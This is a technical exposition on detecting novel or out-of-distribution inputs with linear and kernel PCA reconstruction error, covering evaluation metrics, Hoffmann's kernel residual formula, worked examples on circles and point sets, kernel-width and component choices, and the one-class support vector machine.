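# Kernel PCA and nonlinear reconstruction error for detecting novel inputs

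## Novel inputs, network features and the linear reconstruction error

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a system learned from. Without it, a classifier of food photographs assigns a dish to every image, even a selfie. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives this example and a more serious one, in which a driving system should hand control to the driver when it encounters something on the road that was absent from its training data.

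Some novelty detectors learn the region that ordinary data occupy and flag new points that fall far from it. Principal component analysis (PCA), which Karl Pearson introduced in 1901, fits a flat region, such as a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Kernel PCA maps the data nonlinearly before applying PCA, so the region can curve.

Several names describe nearly the same task. In the scheme of Yang and colleagues, anomaly detection covers any departure from a defined normality, such as a defect on an assembly line. Novelty detection looks for new categories and treats them as material for further learning rather than as faults. Out-of-distribution detection, a term that dates from 2017, usually also requires a classifier to keep its accuracy on the ordinary classes. These differences matter little for the mathematics. In-distribution data resemble the data that the detector or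 its underlying network learned from, while a novel input comes from some other distribution.

### What a detector receives and returns

The detector learns only from in-distribution data. Because nobody knows in advance what the novel inputs will look like, it cannot learn a border between two classes as an ordinary classifier does. After training, it takes one new input at a time and returns a score. In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) give the usual rule, which classifies an input as in-distribution if its score S(x) is above a threshold s and as novel if the score is below s. If the detector measures distance from the region of in-distribution data, the score is the negative of that distance.

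The detector can work on features from a neural network classifier instead of the raw image. The classifier passes an image through many layers, and its last linear layer turns a vector of intermediate numbers, written z, into one output per class. The numbers in z are the network features. MobileNet, a compact image classifier, reduces a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels from 150,528 numbers to 1,280 features. The detector takes z from a trained network and leaves the classifier unchanged. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a sequel under the same main title, gives practical reasons for using this layer. The class outputs contain only coarse information, and computing gradients requires an extra backward pass through the network, whereas the classifier already computes the features in its forward pass.

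### FPR95 and AUROC

Papers mainly report two numbers, both of which can be calculated in a small example. Suppose a detector assigns 20 in-distribution test inputs distances from 0.1 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1, and five novel inputs the distances 0.95, 1.55, 1.85, 2.5 and 3.0.

A distance threshold of 1.9 accepts 19 of the 20 ordinary inputs (95%) and three of the five novel ones. FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, is the share of novel inputs wrongly accepted at this threshold. Here it is 60%, and lower is better. "Positive" means in-distribution, which is the opposite of what readers familiar with medical testing would expect. In the counts given in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022), a false positive is a novel input that is accepted. An ordinary input flagged as novel is a false negative.

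AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that the detector rates a random novel input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. The example has 20 × 5 = 100 such pairs. The novel input at 0.95 lies farther out than 9 of the ordinary inputs, the one at 1.55 farther than 15, the one at 1.85 farther than 18, and the remaining two farther than all 20. The detector therefore orders 82 of the 100 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 82%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

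The same detector can therefore have a fair AUROC and a poor FPR95, and some real detectors do. Fang and colleagues list a simple baseline that uses the highest class probability as its score. With ResNet50, a standard image classifier trained on the ImageNet-1K collection of photographs, this baseline averages an AUROC of 82% and an FPR95 of 67% over four sets of novel images.

Neither measure depends on how rare novel inputs are in practice, so a detector can score well and still raise mostly false alarms. At the FPR95 threshold, one ordinary input in twenty raises an alarm. If one input in a thousand is novel, false alarms outnumber true ones by about fifty to one, even for a detector that catches every novel input.

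### PCA and its residual

Let the training data give N feature vectors, each with m entries. PCA turns them into a detector as follows.

1. Compute the mean μ of the N vectors.
2. Subtract μ from each vector and form the covariance matrix, an m-by-m table of how each pair of features varies together. It is the sum of (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ over the training data. (Many texts also divide by N, which rescales the table and changes nothing that follows.)
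3. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix. They are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue proportional to the variance of the data along it.
4. Keep the q eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and make them the columns of a matrix U. Their span is the principal subspace.
5. Centre a new point z and project it. The vector UUᵀ(z − μ) is the point of the principal subspace nearest to z − μ.
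6. Measure what the projection left out:

e(z) = ‖(z − μ) − UUᵀ(z − μ)‖

This length is the residual. Most papers call it the reconstruction error, because the projection rebuilds the point from only q numbers and the residual is the distance between the rebuilt point and the original. By Pythagoras' theorem, its square can also be written as e(z)² = ‖z − μ‖² − ‖Uᵀ(z − μ)‖², which is the squared length of the centred point minus the squared length of its projection.

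People usually choose q using the explained variance ratio, the share of the total variance that the q directions keep. If q is too small, the residual includes ordinary variation, so ordinary inputs look novel. If q = m, the subspace is the whole space and every residual is zero.

The subspace that keeps the directions of greatest variance also minimises the mean squared residual of the training data, so the choice is not arbitrary for a detector. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) sets out this equivalence and treats PCA as the default baseline among reconstruction methods. It also states the manifold assumption behind many such methods, that ordinary data lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the space around it. PCA also needs that surface to be flat.

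For example, the training points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) have mean (2, 2), and all their variance runs along the diagonal, so with q = 1 the principal subspace is the diagonal direction. The new point (3, 1) becomes (1, −1) after centring. This vector is perpendicular to the diagonal, so its projection is zero and its residual is √2, about 1.41. All three training points have residual 0, so the detector easily rejects (3, 1).

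The point (10, 10) lies about 9.9 from the nearest training point, much farther than (3, 1) does, but its residual is 0. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that this happens for PCA in general. If we project a training point onto the principal subspace and then move it along the subspace, away from the data, it can end up arbitrarily far from every training point and still reconstruct perfectly, because it remains in the subspace. PCA optimises for low residuals on ordinary data, but nothing in the procedure makes the residuals of novel data high. They are high only if the novel inputs happen to lie outside the subspace.

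The linear residual can detect novel inputs because they rarely lie exactly in a given subspace of a 1,280-dimensional space. This reasoning applies only when the ordinary data are close to flat.

### Where every flat model fails

Suppose the training points are evenly spread on the unit circle, and the novel input is the centre, (0, 0). A person who sees the plot can easily see that this input is novel, because the data form a ring and the new point is in the hole.

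The mean of the training points is (0, 0), which is also the novel input. The variance is the same in every direction, so any axis can be the first principal component, including the horizontal one. With q = 1 and the horizontal axis, the residual of a point (x, y) is its distance from that axis, |y|. The training point (0, 1) has residual 1 and the novel centre has residual 0, so the detector wrongly ranks the training point as more novel. A threshold that accepts 95% of the circle accepts every point with |y| up to about 0.997, which is an infinitely long horizontal strip that covers almost the whole hole. If all novel inputs fall at the centre, the AUROC is 0%, far worse than guessing.

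No other choice of q works either. With q = 2, the principal subspace is the whole plane, so every point in it has residual 0 and the detector cannot distinguish between inputs. With q = 0, the residual is the distance from the mean, which is 1 for each training point and again 0 for the centre.

More training data would not change these numbers. The circle is a one-dimensional curve in a two-dimensional space, so it satisfies the manifold assumption and violates only the assumption of flatness.

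Whether network features are curved in a comparable way is an empirical question. The linear residual alone performs poorly on features of ImageNet images, and Fang and colleagues suggest this is "possibly" because no linear subspace separates ordinary from novel features. Their caution is right, since a poor score could have other causes.

### Kernels and kernel space

One way to get a curved model is to bend the data first and then fit a flat one. Take points in the plane and map each to three coordinates:

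φ(x₁, x₂) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²)

The inner product of two mapped points, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products, simplifies to (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)², the square of the inner product of the original points. For x = (1, 0) and y = (0.6, 0.8), the original inner product is 0.6, and its square is 0.36. Mapping the points first gives φ(x) = (1, 0, 0) and φ(y) ≈ (0.36, 0.68, 0.64), whose inner product is also 0.36.

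A kernel is a function k(x, y) that equals the inner product of x and y after both are mapped into another space, called the kernel space. Much of the literature calls this the "feature space", which is confusing here because network features are something different.

Computing the kernel directly avoids the work of mapping the points. For the 1,280 features of MobileNet, the squared inner product corresponds to a mapping with 819,840 coordinates, but computing it takes only one inner product of 1,280 terms and one squaring. This is one of the polynomial kernels, (a + x·y)ᵖ, all of which have explicit mappings of finite dimension, as *Interpolation with the polynomial kernels* (2022) sets out. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the constant γ. Its kernel space has infinitely many dimensions, so no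 computer can write down the mapped point, but the kernel value is as easy to compute as a distance.

Using a kernel also doesn't require knowing the mapping in advance. A theorem in *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning* (2009) guarantees that a suitable mapping exists exactly when the function k is positive definite. This means that k is symmetric and that, for any finite set of points, the table of kernel values between them, called the kernel matrix, has no negative eigenvalue.

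Distances and projections in kernel space can be computed from kernel values alone. The squared distance between two mapped points is k(x, x) − 2k(x, y) + k(y, y), which for the pair above is 1 − 0.72 + 1 = 1.28. The squared residual can also be computed this way, because its Pythagorean form uses only lengths and projections. PCA can therefore run in kernel space without the mapped coordinates. A flat subspace there corresponds to a curved region among the original points. For example, the three-coordinate mapping sends the unit circle into a plane that does not contain the mapped centre.

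The companion page to *Kernel PCA for novelty detection* (2007) demonstrates the method on two-dimensional point sets, including a spiral, and measures novelty by the residual in kernel space. Applying the method to network features is harder because the datasets are much larger. Linear PCA on MobileNet features needs a covariance matrix of 1,280 by 1,280 entries, however many training images there are, but the kernel matrix has a row and a column for each training image. For the 1,281,167 training images in ImageNet-1K, that makes about 1.6 trillion entries, a million times as many as in the covariance matrix, or some 13 terabytes at eight bytes each. The time to find the eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of images, and Fang and colleagues call the exact computation at this size nearly prohibitive. Linear PCA fits a flat model, which may miss novel inputs that a curved model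 would detect, but it takes very little computation. This raises the question of when a curved model detects more than a flat one, and how much computation it requires.

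## How kernel PCA computes a nonlinear residual

For images of 16 by 16 pixels, a polynomial kernel of degree five corresponds to a kernel space of about ten billion dimensions. Ordinary PCA in that space would need a covariance matrix with 10²⁰ entries, and with a Gaussian kernel the matrix would be infinite. Schölkopf, Smola and Müller showed in *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem* (1998) that the same PCA can be computed from a matrix with just one row and one column per training point. They called the method kernel PCA and used the projections onto the principal components as features for recognising handwritten digits. Novelty detection uses what those projections leave out, which takes one more step to compute.

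### Eigenvectors as combinations of training points

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the training points and φ the mapping into kernel space. Write φ̃(x) for the mapped point φ(x) minus the mean of the mapped training points. As in linear PCA, the covariance matrix C is the sum of φ̃(xᵢ)φ̃(xᵢ)ᵀ over the training data, and an eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ satisfies λv = Cv. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives

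λv = Σᵢ (φ̃(xᵢ)·v) φ̃(xᵢ)

Each bracket is a single number, so if λ is not zero, v is a weighted sum of the centred training points, v = Σᵢ αᵢφ̃(xᵢ). The n weights αᵢ determine v even if it has infinitely many coordinates.

To find the weights, substitute this sum for v and take the inner product of both sides with each φ̃(xₖ) in turn. The mapped points now occur only inside inner products with one another. These inner products form an n-by-n table, the centred kernel matrix K̃, and the equations become λK̃α = K̃²α. Schölkopf and colleagues prove that it is enough to solve the shorter equation

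K̃α = λα

The longer equation has extra solutions, but each differs from a solution of the shorter equation only by a set of weights for which the weighted sum of the mapped points is zero in kernel space, so both solutions give the same v.

An eigenvector problem in kernel space has become one for an n-by-n matrix, with the same non-zero eigenvalues. (Schölkopf and colleagues divide the covariance matrix by n, which puts an extra factor of n in their version of the equation.) Numerical software returns eigenvectors of length 1. If a is such an eigenvector of K̃, the combination Σᵢ aᵢφ̃(xᵢ) has squared length aᵀK̃a = λ, so it must be divided by √λ to become a unit vector:

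v = (1/√λ) Σᵢ aᵢφ̃(xᵢ)

Linear PCA is kernel PCA with the kernel k(x, y) = x·y. It finds at most two components for points in the plane. With a nonlinear kernel, kernel PCA can find up to n − 1 components for n such points, because n centred points span at most n − 1 dimensions.

### Centring without coordinates

Nobody can write down the mean of the mapped points when they have infinitely many coordinates. Its inner product with any mapped point is still easy to compute, because it is an average of kernel values. Expanding φ̃(x)·φ̃(y) gives the centred kernel:

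k̃(x, y) = k(x, y) − (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/n) Σᵢ k(y, xᵢ) + (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Centering the kernel matrix means subtracting from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adding the mean of the whole matrix. The same formula centers a new point's kernel values, with all averages taken over the training data, so the point's score does not depend on which other test points are scored with it.

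The projection of a new point x onto the component v is then

f(x) = (1/√λ) Σᵢ aᵢ k̃(xᵢ, x)

### Hoffmann's formula

Heiko Hoffmann made the residual in kernel space a measure of novelty in his 2007 article *Kernel PCA for novelty detection*. He had derived the formula two years earlier in a thesis on robot control, where it helped to complete partial patterns. The derivation starts in Hoffmann (2005), in *Spherical potential*, with a detector that keeps no components at all and measures the squared distance of a mapped point from the mean:

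k̃(x, x) = k(x, x) − (2/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

This quantity is the centred self-similarity of x. With a Gaussian kernel, its first term is always 1 and its last term is the same for every x, so only the average kernel value between x and the training points affects the ranking. That average is proportional to the density given by the Parzen window, an older estimator that adds up Gaussian bumps centred on the training points. At q = 0, kernel PCA therefore ranks inputs by their Parzen window density.

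*Cylindrical potential*, the next part of the thesis, subtracts the squared projections onto the q components with the largest eigenvalues:

e(x)² = k̃(x, x) − f₁(x)² − … − f_q(x)²

This is the Pythagorean form of the linear residual, with kernel values in place of coordinates. The discarded directions may be infinite in number, but the formula never visits them. Nor does it rebuild an input, despite the name "reconstruction error", because the comparison takes place entirely in kernel space. (Finding an actual image or feature vector that corresponds to the projected point is a separate and harder problem.)

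The formula has changed little since. *Sparse Kernel PCA for Outlier Detection* (2018) uses Hoffmann's formula but looks for components that take less computation. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), a benchmark study, gives the same expression for exact kernel PCA.

### A circle with four training points

Every linear residual failed on the unit circle. We can try the kernel k(x, y) = (x·y)² on it by hand, starting with the four training points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

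Two training points on the same axis have kernel value 1, and two on different axes have kernel value 0. Every row of the kernel matrix therefore has mean 0.5, as does the whole matrix. Centring subtracts 0.5 twice and adds it once, which leaves

K̃ =
| | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(1, 0)** | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **(−1, 0)** | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **(0, 1)** | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
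| **(0, −1)** | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Multiplying this matrix by a = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) gives 2a, so a is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. The eigenvalues sum to 2, the sum of the diagonal entries, and none can be negative. The other three are therefore zero, and the model has one component.

The new point (2, 0) has a kernel value of 16 with itself and values of 4, 4, 0 and 0 with the training points, with mean 2. Its centred self-similarity is 16 − 2 × 2 + 0.5 = 12.5. Its centred kernel values with the training points are 2, 2, −2 and −2, so the weighted sum with a is 4 and the projection is 4/√2. The squared projection is 8, so the squared residual is 12.5 − 8 = 4.5.

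For the centre of the circle, (0, 0), all uncentred kernel values are zero. Its self-similarity after centring is 0.5 and its projection is 0, so its squared residual is 0.5. A training point also has a centred self-similarity of 0.5, but its squared projection is 0.5, so its residual is 0. The two points are therefore equally far from the mean in kernel space, and subtracting the squared projection separates them.

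The detector works so far, but it makes a mistake at 45 degrees. The point (0.71, 0.71) lies on the circle, yet its squared residual is 0.5, the same as the centre's. All four training points lie on an axis, so the middle coordinate of the kernel's three-coordinate mapping, √2·x₁x₂, is zero for each of them. Because the training data don't vary in that direction, PCA finds no component along it, and any variation there counts toward the residual.

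Four more training points, halfway between the first four, supply the missing direction. The mean in kernel space stays where it was, and the centred matrix, now eight by eight, has two non-zero eigenvalues, both equal to 2. Keeping both components (q = 2) gives a residual that depends only on the distance r of a point from the centre:

e(x) = |r² − 1| / √2

It is zero on the whole circle, including all the places between training points, and positive everywhere else.

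| New point | Centred self-similarity | Squared residual, four training points | Squared residual, eight training points |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0) | 12.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Four extra points repair the curved model, although extra data could not help the linear model on the circle. The repair works so well because the quadratic kernel happens to suit circles. The circle lies in a plane in kernel space, and eight points are more than enough to determine that plane. However, the residual inside the circle never exceeds 0.71, its value at the centre, while outside the circle it grows without limit and already reaches 0.71 at radius 1.41.

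The centring step is essential in this example. The mapping sends (0, 0) to the origin of kernel space, and uncentred PCA fits subspaces that pass through the origin. Without centring, the centre of the circle would therefore have a residual of exactly zero for every choice of q, the same failure as in linear PCA. Pozza (2017), a technical report with the same title as Hoffmann's article, describes a similar problem in uncentred linear PCA. Halving the length of a training vector also halves its residual, so a clearly abnormal measurement can fit the model better than the training data. The problem is less serious with a Gaussian kernel, because every mapped point has length 1 and so none lands on the origin.

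### The part inside the training span and the part outside it

Subtracting the kept projections leaves two different things in the residual. One part lies along discarded components, directions in which the training data do vary, but less than along the kept ones. The other part lies outside the span of the centred training points altogether, in directions in which they do not vary at all. Written out, with p for the number of non-zero eigenvalues,

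in-span part = f_{q+1}(x)² + … + f_p(x)²

out-of-span part = k̃(x, x) − f₁(x)² − … − f_p(x)²

and the two add up to e(x)². A training point has no out-of-span part, by definition. A new point can have both.

When every non-zero component is kept in the circle example, no in-span directions are discarded, so the entire residual is out-of-span. A score built only from discarded in-span directions would therefore be zero at every point in the plane, including the centre and (2, 0).

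Fang and colleagues prove that the residual equals the length of the projection onto all the components that PCA does not keep, which is correct as long as these include the directions of zero variance. They then express this length in kernel values using the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. The eigenvectors of this n-by-n matrix can represent only directions within the span of the n training points, so the kernel version omits the part of the residual outside that span. Their 2025 sequel keeps this version.

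In one of their experiments, on 5,000 training images from CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, the kernel-matrix version detected novel inputs less well than versions that compute the mapped coordinates explicitly. That is a fair result about their formula but weak evidence about Hoffmann's, because theirs omits the part of the residual outside the span of the training images. This omission may not fully explain the result. One of their two kernels is an inner product of normalised features, whose kernel space has finitely many dimensions, and the 5,000 images may well span all of it, leaving no residual outside the span. As printed, their formula also lacks centring and division by √λ. Without that division, each discarded projection is multiplied by √λ, so the directions in which the training data vary least hardly affect the score, although unusual values there should count most.

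Pozza gives two reasons for preferring the full residual to the in-span index that Reynders, Wursten and De Roeck proposed for monitoring the condition of buildings and bridges. The in-span index misses anomalies outside the training span, and computing it means dividing by the square roots of eigenvalues close to zero, which magnifies rounding errors. Hoffmann's formula involves only the q largest eigenvalues. In Pozza's numerical examples, however, the two indexes did not differ substantially. Leaving out the component outside the training span is a mathematical error, but its effect on detection depends on where the novel inputs fall.

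### Very distant points under a Gaussian kernel

The difference between the two parts is easiest to see with a Gaussian kernel. Its kernel matrix has full rank for any set of distinct points, as Hoffmann notes, so the n centred training points span n − 1 dimensions. The kernel space has infinitely many dimensions, so infinitely many lie outside that span.

For three training points on a line at −1, 0 and 1, with γ = 1, the kernel value is 0.368 between neighbouring points and 0.018 between the two end points. The centred kernel matrix has two non-zero eigenvalues, 0.982 and 0.516. With q = 1, kernel PCA keeps the first component and leaves the second in the residual.

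| Point | In-span part | Out-of-span part | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 (training) | 0.086 | 0 | 0.086 |
| 0 (training) | 0.344 | 0 | 0.344 |
| 0.5 (new) | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.161 |
| 4 (new) | 0.018 | 1.483 | 1.501 |

The point at 4 is far from every training point, but its in-span part is smaller than any of theirs, so a detector using this part alone would rank it as the most ordinary point in the table. Its kernel values with the training points are already almost zero, so moving it to 4,000 would not change the figures to three decimals.

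When all the kernel values k(x, xᵢ) vanish, the centred value k̃(xᵢ, x) equals the mean of the whole kernel matrix minus the mean of row i, which is generally not zero. The projections then depend only on the training set. If all the rows have the same mean, as they do for evenly spaced points on a circle, every projection of a distant point is exactly zero, and so is its in-span part.

The out-of-span part, by contrast, keeps the squared residual of a very distant input at 1 or more, for any training set and any q. A kernel value of zero means that two mapped points are perpendicular, so a very distant input maps to a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to every mapped training point. The kept components, drawn through the mean, all lie within the span of the mapped training points, and every point in that span is at least 1 away from this vector.

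Under a Gaussian kernel, the total variance per point is less than 1, so if the kept components explain 99% of the variance, the mean squared residual over the training data is below 0.01. A distant point's squared residual is more than a hundred times this average.

The squared residual is also bounded by the centred self-similarity, which for a Gaussian kernel is at most 1 plus the mean of the kernel matrix, and hence at most 2. In the three-point example the bound is 1.501, and a distant point reaches it because its projection onto the single kept component is zero. Beyond a certain distance, the detector can still flag an input but can no longer distinguish how far away it is, which hardly matters for a yes-or-no decision.

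Tan, Ottewill and Thornhill (2020), in *Monitoring Statistics and Tuning of Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, derive the finite, non-zero limit for use in monitoring industrial plants. Their example has two process variables that normally follow a straight-line relationship, and three abnormal readings. The first reading keeps to the relationship but lies far outside the usual range, like the point (10, 10) that the linear residual could not detect. The second stays within the range but breaks the relationship, and the third lies outside the range and breaks the relationship. Linear PCA needs the residual to detect a broken relationship and a second statistic, Hotelling's T², to detect readings far outside the range. T² is the sum of the squared projections onto the kept components, each divided by its eigenvalue. With a Gaussian kernel, the residual alone detected all three readings.

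T² stops working far from the training data. It is low near the middle of the data, rises, and then falls again as a point moves away, because the kept projections of a distant point settle at small constants. In one of their examples, an alarm for unusually low T² would go off only at about one and a half times the distance at which the residual alarm does. An alarm for high T² would miss the most extreme readings. In kernel PCA, the residual therefore has to be used to measure how far out a point is, because the kept projections can't measure this as they do in linear PCA.

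These guarantees apply to points whose distance from all the training data is large compared with the kernel width. Between nearby training points, the result depends on γ, and a badly chosen value can make ordinary inputs look novel or reduce the curved model to a linear one.

### Training and test costs

Training on n points requires computing the kernel value of every pair, which takes about n²/2 evaluations because the kernel is symmetric. Memory grows with n² and the time for a full eigendecomposition with n³, which makes the exact computation nearly prohibitive for ImageNet-1K.

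A detector needs only the q largest eigenvalues, and Schölkopf and colleagues point to iterative methods that compute these without the rest. These methods save time but still use all n² kernel values. In their experiments with handwritten digits, Schölkopf and colleagues used a smaller matrix, built from 3,000 of the roughly 7,300 training images.

Scoring a new point takes n kernel evaluations, one for each training point. All q projections reuse these n values, so each extra component adds only about n multiplications. The detector can compute the averages over the training data in advance, but it must keep all n training points in memory while it is in use, whereas a linear detector keeps only the mean and q directions after training.

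Schölkopf and colleagues also describe how to speed up scoring by replacing each component's sum over n training points with a sum over m < n chosen points. An optimiser adjusts those points and their weights to bring the shorter sum as close as possible to the original component, again using only kernel values. Scoring a test point then takes m kernel evaluations instead of n, but training takes longer. In the *Discussion* of Hoffmann's thesis, computing the kernel matrix and 15 components for a small two-dimensional dataset took about 14 seconds on a desktop computer of the time, and finding a reduced set of 85 points took another 101 seconds. The method doesn't reduce the memory needed for training, because it needs the full kernel matrix before the reduction can begin.

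## Kernel width, number of components and the alarm threshold

A kernel PCA detector with a Gaussian kernel needs three settings: the constant γ, the number of components q, and the residual above which it raises an alarm. A larger γ makes the kernel narrower. Many papers give a width σ instead of γ, but they do not all define σ the same way. Hoffmann's definition corresponds to γ = 1/(2σ²), and Tan and colleagues' to γ = 1/σ².

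### Wide kernels and the linear limit

When γ times the squared distance between two points is small, the first-order expansion of the exponential is accurate:

exp(−γ‖x − y‖²) ≈ 1 − γ‖x‖² − γ‖y‖² + 2γ x·y

Centring cancels every term that depends on only one of the two points, as well as the constant. Only the inner product survives:

k̃(x, y) ≈ 2γ (x − μ)·(y − μ)

Tan and colleagues show that when γ is small, and the Gaussian kernel therefore wide, the centred kernel is approximately 2γ times the centred linear kernel. The components are then approximately those of ordinary PCA, and the squared residual is about 2γ times the linear one. Since a constant factor doesn't change the ranking of inputs, the detector ranks them almost as linear PCA would, but takes much more computation.

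The approximation has to hold for the new point as well as for the training data. Take the training points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) again, with q = 1. The linear residual detected (3, 1) but was zero at the distant point (10, 10). Dividing the squared kernel residual by 2γ makes it comparable with the linear one:

| γ | (3, 1) | (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 20.6 |
| 0.0001 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
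| 0.00001 | 2.0 | 0.24 |
| Linear PCA | 2 | 0 |

At γ = 0.001 the training points are well inside the linear regime, but the detector still scores (10, 10) as far more unusual than the other point. The linear blind spot returns only when γ is small compared with the inverse squared distance of the novel input.

Tan and colleagues also tested 500 points scattered around a parabola. With a very wide kernel, two components explained 99% of the variance, the same number of components as in linear PCA. Two components span the plane, so the linear residual is zero everywhere and the alarm boundary depends only on the small terms that the expansion drops. The boundary no longer followed the parabola, and a detector with such a boundary misses novel inputs.

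### Narrow kernels

As γ grows, the kernel value between any two distinct points falls towards zero. In the limit, the mapped training points are perpendicular unit vectors, and the centred kernel matrix has n − 1 eigenvalues equal to 1 and one equal to 0. The variance is then the same in every direction the centred points span, so PCA cannot summarise the data with a few components.

With a very narrow kernel and 1,000 training points, explaining 99% of the variance takes 990 of the 999 components. The mean squared residual of the training points is 0.009. A new point, however ordinary, has kernel values near zero with all of them, and its squared residual is 1.001. The detector therefore rejects every point outside its training set.

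The three training points at −1, 0 and 1 show the same effect. At γ = 100, new points at 0.5 and 4 both have a squared residual of 1.33. On the parabola, Tan and colleagues found that a narrow kernel produced a boundary that followed the noise in the training data, so new points from the same source would raise false alarms.

A useful kernel is wide enough that kernels centred on neighbouring training points overlap, and narrow enough to resolve the bends and holes in the data. Both conditions can hold only if the training points are dense enough, which is one reason to want a large training set even though it requires more computation.

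### From a density estimate to a tight boundary

A kernel PCA detector that uses a Gaussian kernel and keeps no components ranks inputs by their Parzen density, the sum of Gaussian functions centred on the training points. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* uses this equivalence to connect reconstruction methods with density estimation.

Each added component subtracts one squared projection from the squared residual. For the three training points with γ = 1, the values change as follows:

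| q | −1 or 1 (training) | 0 (training) | 0.5 (new) | 4 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.577 | 0.344 | 0.392 | 1.501 |
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.344 | 0.161 | 1.501 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.099 | 1.483 |

At q = 0, the new point in the gap has a lower residual than the training points at the two ends because it has more neighbours nearby. A density threshold loose enough to accept the ends therefore also accepts the new point in the gap. The first component lowers the residual at the ends but not at the middle point, where its projection is zero. With both components, every training point has a lower residual than any new point.

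As the number of components q increases, the residual falls to zero at every training point, including measurement errors, so a large q draws the boundary around noise too. A small q gives a loose boundary that cuts off sparse regions and includes gaps between dense ones. In *Discussion*, Hoffmann therefore advises using a larger q to improve the fit only when the data contain no noise.

### Hoffmann's experiments

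Hoffmann's thesis has the clearest numbers on this trade-off. One dataset had 850 points spread evenly over a ring, a line and a square, and another had 700 points in a vortex. The *Methods* chapter lists σ = 0.3 for both, or γ ≈ 5.6.

*Quality measure for a potential field* describes Hoffmann's score, which a detector can't improve simply by accepting more of the plane. The score is the percentage of data points inside the contour of constant residual that encloses the same area as the true shape. A perfect match scores 100%.

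Hoffmann (2005), in *Spherical compared to cylindrical potential*, compared q = 0, the Parzen case, with q = 40:

| Shape | Quality, q = 0 | Quality, q = 40 | Variance explained by 40 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, line and square | 68.2% | 93.7% | 94.5% |
| Vortex | 25.6% | 95.0% | 99.0% |

Forty components are few compared with 850 points, so memorising individual points can't account for much of the gain. The comparison is less fair to the Parzen estimator because both detectors used the same σ, and a narrower kernel would probably have suited the density estimate better, especially on the thin arms of the vortex. The experiment shows that the components help at a given width, a weaker claim than Hoffmann's conclusion that his method is better than the Parzen estimator.

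The results did not depend on fine tuning. On the ring, line and square, quality levelled off at about 30 components, and with 20 components it hardly changed over the kernel widths Hoffmann tried.

The 2007 article, *Kernel PCA for novelty detection*, added tests on two real datasets, handwritten digits and breast-cancer cytology. Its abstract claims "competitive performance" on these and on the two-dimensional shapes, but does not claim that kernel PCA beats the alternatives.

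### Choosing γ and q

Hoffmann recommends a σ between 10% and 50% of the square root of the total variance V, the sum of the eigenvalues of the ordinary covariance matrix. This corresponds to a γ between 2/V and 50/V. He suggests choosing q by the explained variance in kernel space and considers further components useless once it reaches 99%. Tan and colleagues also use 99%.

The rule for σ comes from low-dimensional data and may not carry over to high-dimensional data. The mean squared distance between two random points from the same distribution is 2V. At that distance, the kernel value is about 0.02 for γ = 2/V and practically zero (e⁻¹⁰⁰) for γ = 50/V. These small values are harmless in two-dimensional data, because every point has much closer neighbours. In high-dimensional data, a point's nearest neighbours are often almost as far away as everything else. The upper end of Hoffmann's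 range for γ could therefore make all the mapped points perpendicular to each other.

The explained variance rule still requires a good choice of γ, since it keeps almost every component when the kernel is very narrow. Choosing γ by minimising the residual on held-out ordinary data always favours the widest kernel, because every residual shrinks towards zero as γ does. Hoffmann's quality measure avoids this problem by fixing the enclosed area, but it needs evenly spread data in a region of known size.

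Tan and colleagues list several methods used to choose γ, including rules of thumb, cross-validation and direct optimisation of the detection rate. Direct optimisation needs examples of novel inputs, and the resulting γ suits novel inputs like those examples.

### The one-class support vector machine

The usual kernel-based rival looks for a boundary directly. The one-class support vector machine maps the training data into kernel space and separates most of them from the origin by a flat boundary, with as large a margin as possible. Its score is a weighted sum of bumps,

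g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

with non-negative weights αᵢ that add up to 1. A low value of g raises the alarm.

The setting ν, between 0 and 1, caps each training point's weight at 1/(νn), where n is the number of training points. Schölkopf, Platt and Smola (2000) show in *Kernel Method for Percentile Feature Extraction* that at most a fraction ν of the training points lie outside the boundary, and at least a fraction ν have non-zero weight. The points with non-zero weight are called support vectors. With 1,000 training points and ν = 0.05, at most 50 points lie outside the boundary and at least 50 are support vectors.

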